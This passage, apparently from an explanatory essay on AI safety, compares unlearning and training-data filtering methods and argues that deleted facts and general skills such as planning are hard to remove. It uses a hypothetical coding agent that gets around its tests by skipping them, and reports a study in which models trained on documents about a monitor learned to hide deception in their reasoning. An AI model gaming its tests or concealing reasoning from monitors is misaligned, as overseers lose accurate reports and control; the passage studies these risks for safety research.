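In a more realistic test, the researchers used masking to remove biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. At the same error on general text, the masked model was worse at biology than models trained with either a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, or a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The researchers then trained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model from which biology had not been removed.

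| Method | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The rapid recovery after RMU suggests that RMU leaves much of the knowledge in place and mainly blocks access to it. After masking, the model seems to have to learn the subject almost from scratch. But these models are thousands of times smaller than leading ones, and the experiment measured how well they predict text, not whether they can carry out tasks.

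### Working out a deleted fact again

Even complete removal of a fact may not last if the model can infer it from others. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model forgets that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, both invented people, but still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband. The paper tested four unlearning methods on older models and found that removing a single fact either left enough other facts to deduce it or also erased more than 20% of the model's unrelated facts.

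Similarly, the coding agent may have lost its knowledge of the skip function but still know that test reports list some tests as "skipped", and it could infer from this that the software has a way to skip them.

How much a model seems to have forgotten depends on the kind of inference a question requires. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same facts with direct questions and with questions requiring six forms of reasoning, and measured forgetting as 1 − (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before). One method, applied to a 14-billion-weight model, produced 80% forgetting on direct questions, but accuracy did not fall on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Gradient ascent on the same model produced 29% forgetting on direct questions and 84% on backward ones. Testing only direct questions can therefore overstate or understate forgetting.

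*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the supporting facts as well. Its method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target, including facts that appear in the model's activations but not in its answers. It then picks the set of facts whose removal would break every chain and in which the model has the least total confidence.

Suppose the coding agent can infer the skip function either from the word "skipped" in test reports (confidence 0.5) or from a similar function in another language (0.3). Both routes also need the fact that a settings file can change how tests run (0.9). Removing the settings fact would block both routes, but the method removes the other two facts because their confidences add up to only 0.8. The agent would then be worse at reading test reports. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of a fact's value, since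 a model can assign low confidence to a fact that its users need.

Wang, Niu and colleagues report that removing only the target fact left it easy to infer, while removing every supporting fact seriously damaged the model's usefulness. Removing the selected facts gave deeper forgetting with less damage. But the method can break only the chains of inference it finds, and a model that reasons better can use longer and less obvious ones.

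Ability matters because errors compound across steps. A model that gets each step of a five-step inference right 70% of the time completes the whole inference 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At 95% per step, it succeeds 77% of the time. The same removal could therefore work on one model and fail on its successor, even if both had the same facts left. Soares's round-Earth example is another illustration of this.

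The existing experiments don't show how serious this is. Wu and colleagues found that unlearning worked somewhat better on larger models, but their largest model had 8 billion weights, and they applied fixed logical rules to the remaining facts instead of asking the models to reason. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were not reasoning models and would probably have been poor at long inferences. A better test would remove the same facts from a series of increasingly capable reasoning models and give each one plenty of time to work them out.

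### Why planning is not a topic

Each of these methods requires separating unwanted text from the rest. That is possible for the skip function, which appears in a small number of documents under a recognizable name. But planning appears in recipes, chess commentary, project reports and most novels, and almost any conversation or story requires the reader to work out what other people know and want. Filtering out either skill would remove much of the training text, and masking would require labeling most of it as unwanted.

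Unlearning has a similar difficulty, because the agent uses planning both to get around its tests and to build the missing component. The forget set and the retain set therefore depend on largely the same weights. As in the example with the single weight w, changing γ only moves the model between keeping the skill and losing it.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Earlier researchers found that filtering toxic and harmful text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents but not for tendencies, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Planning, which they did not study, is even less tied to particular facts.

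Blocking the facts a skill uses is more realistic, but it can fail when those facts are individually harmless. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that models may combine such facts for harmful purposes, and that unlearning them could seriously affect beneficial uses.

Some topics may still be worth filtering because of what a model can do with a general skill once it knows about them. Haskins and colleagues found that models trained on documents about a monitor learned to hide deception in their reasoning. A developer could try to leave similar documents out of the training text without removing the ability to plan. But a capable agent might still infer from its instructions or the setup of its tasks that someone is checking its work.
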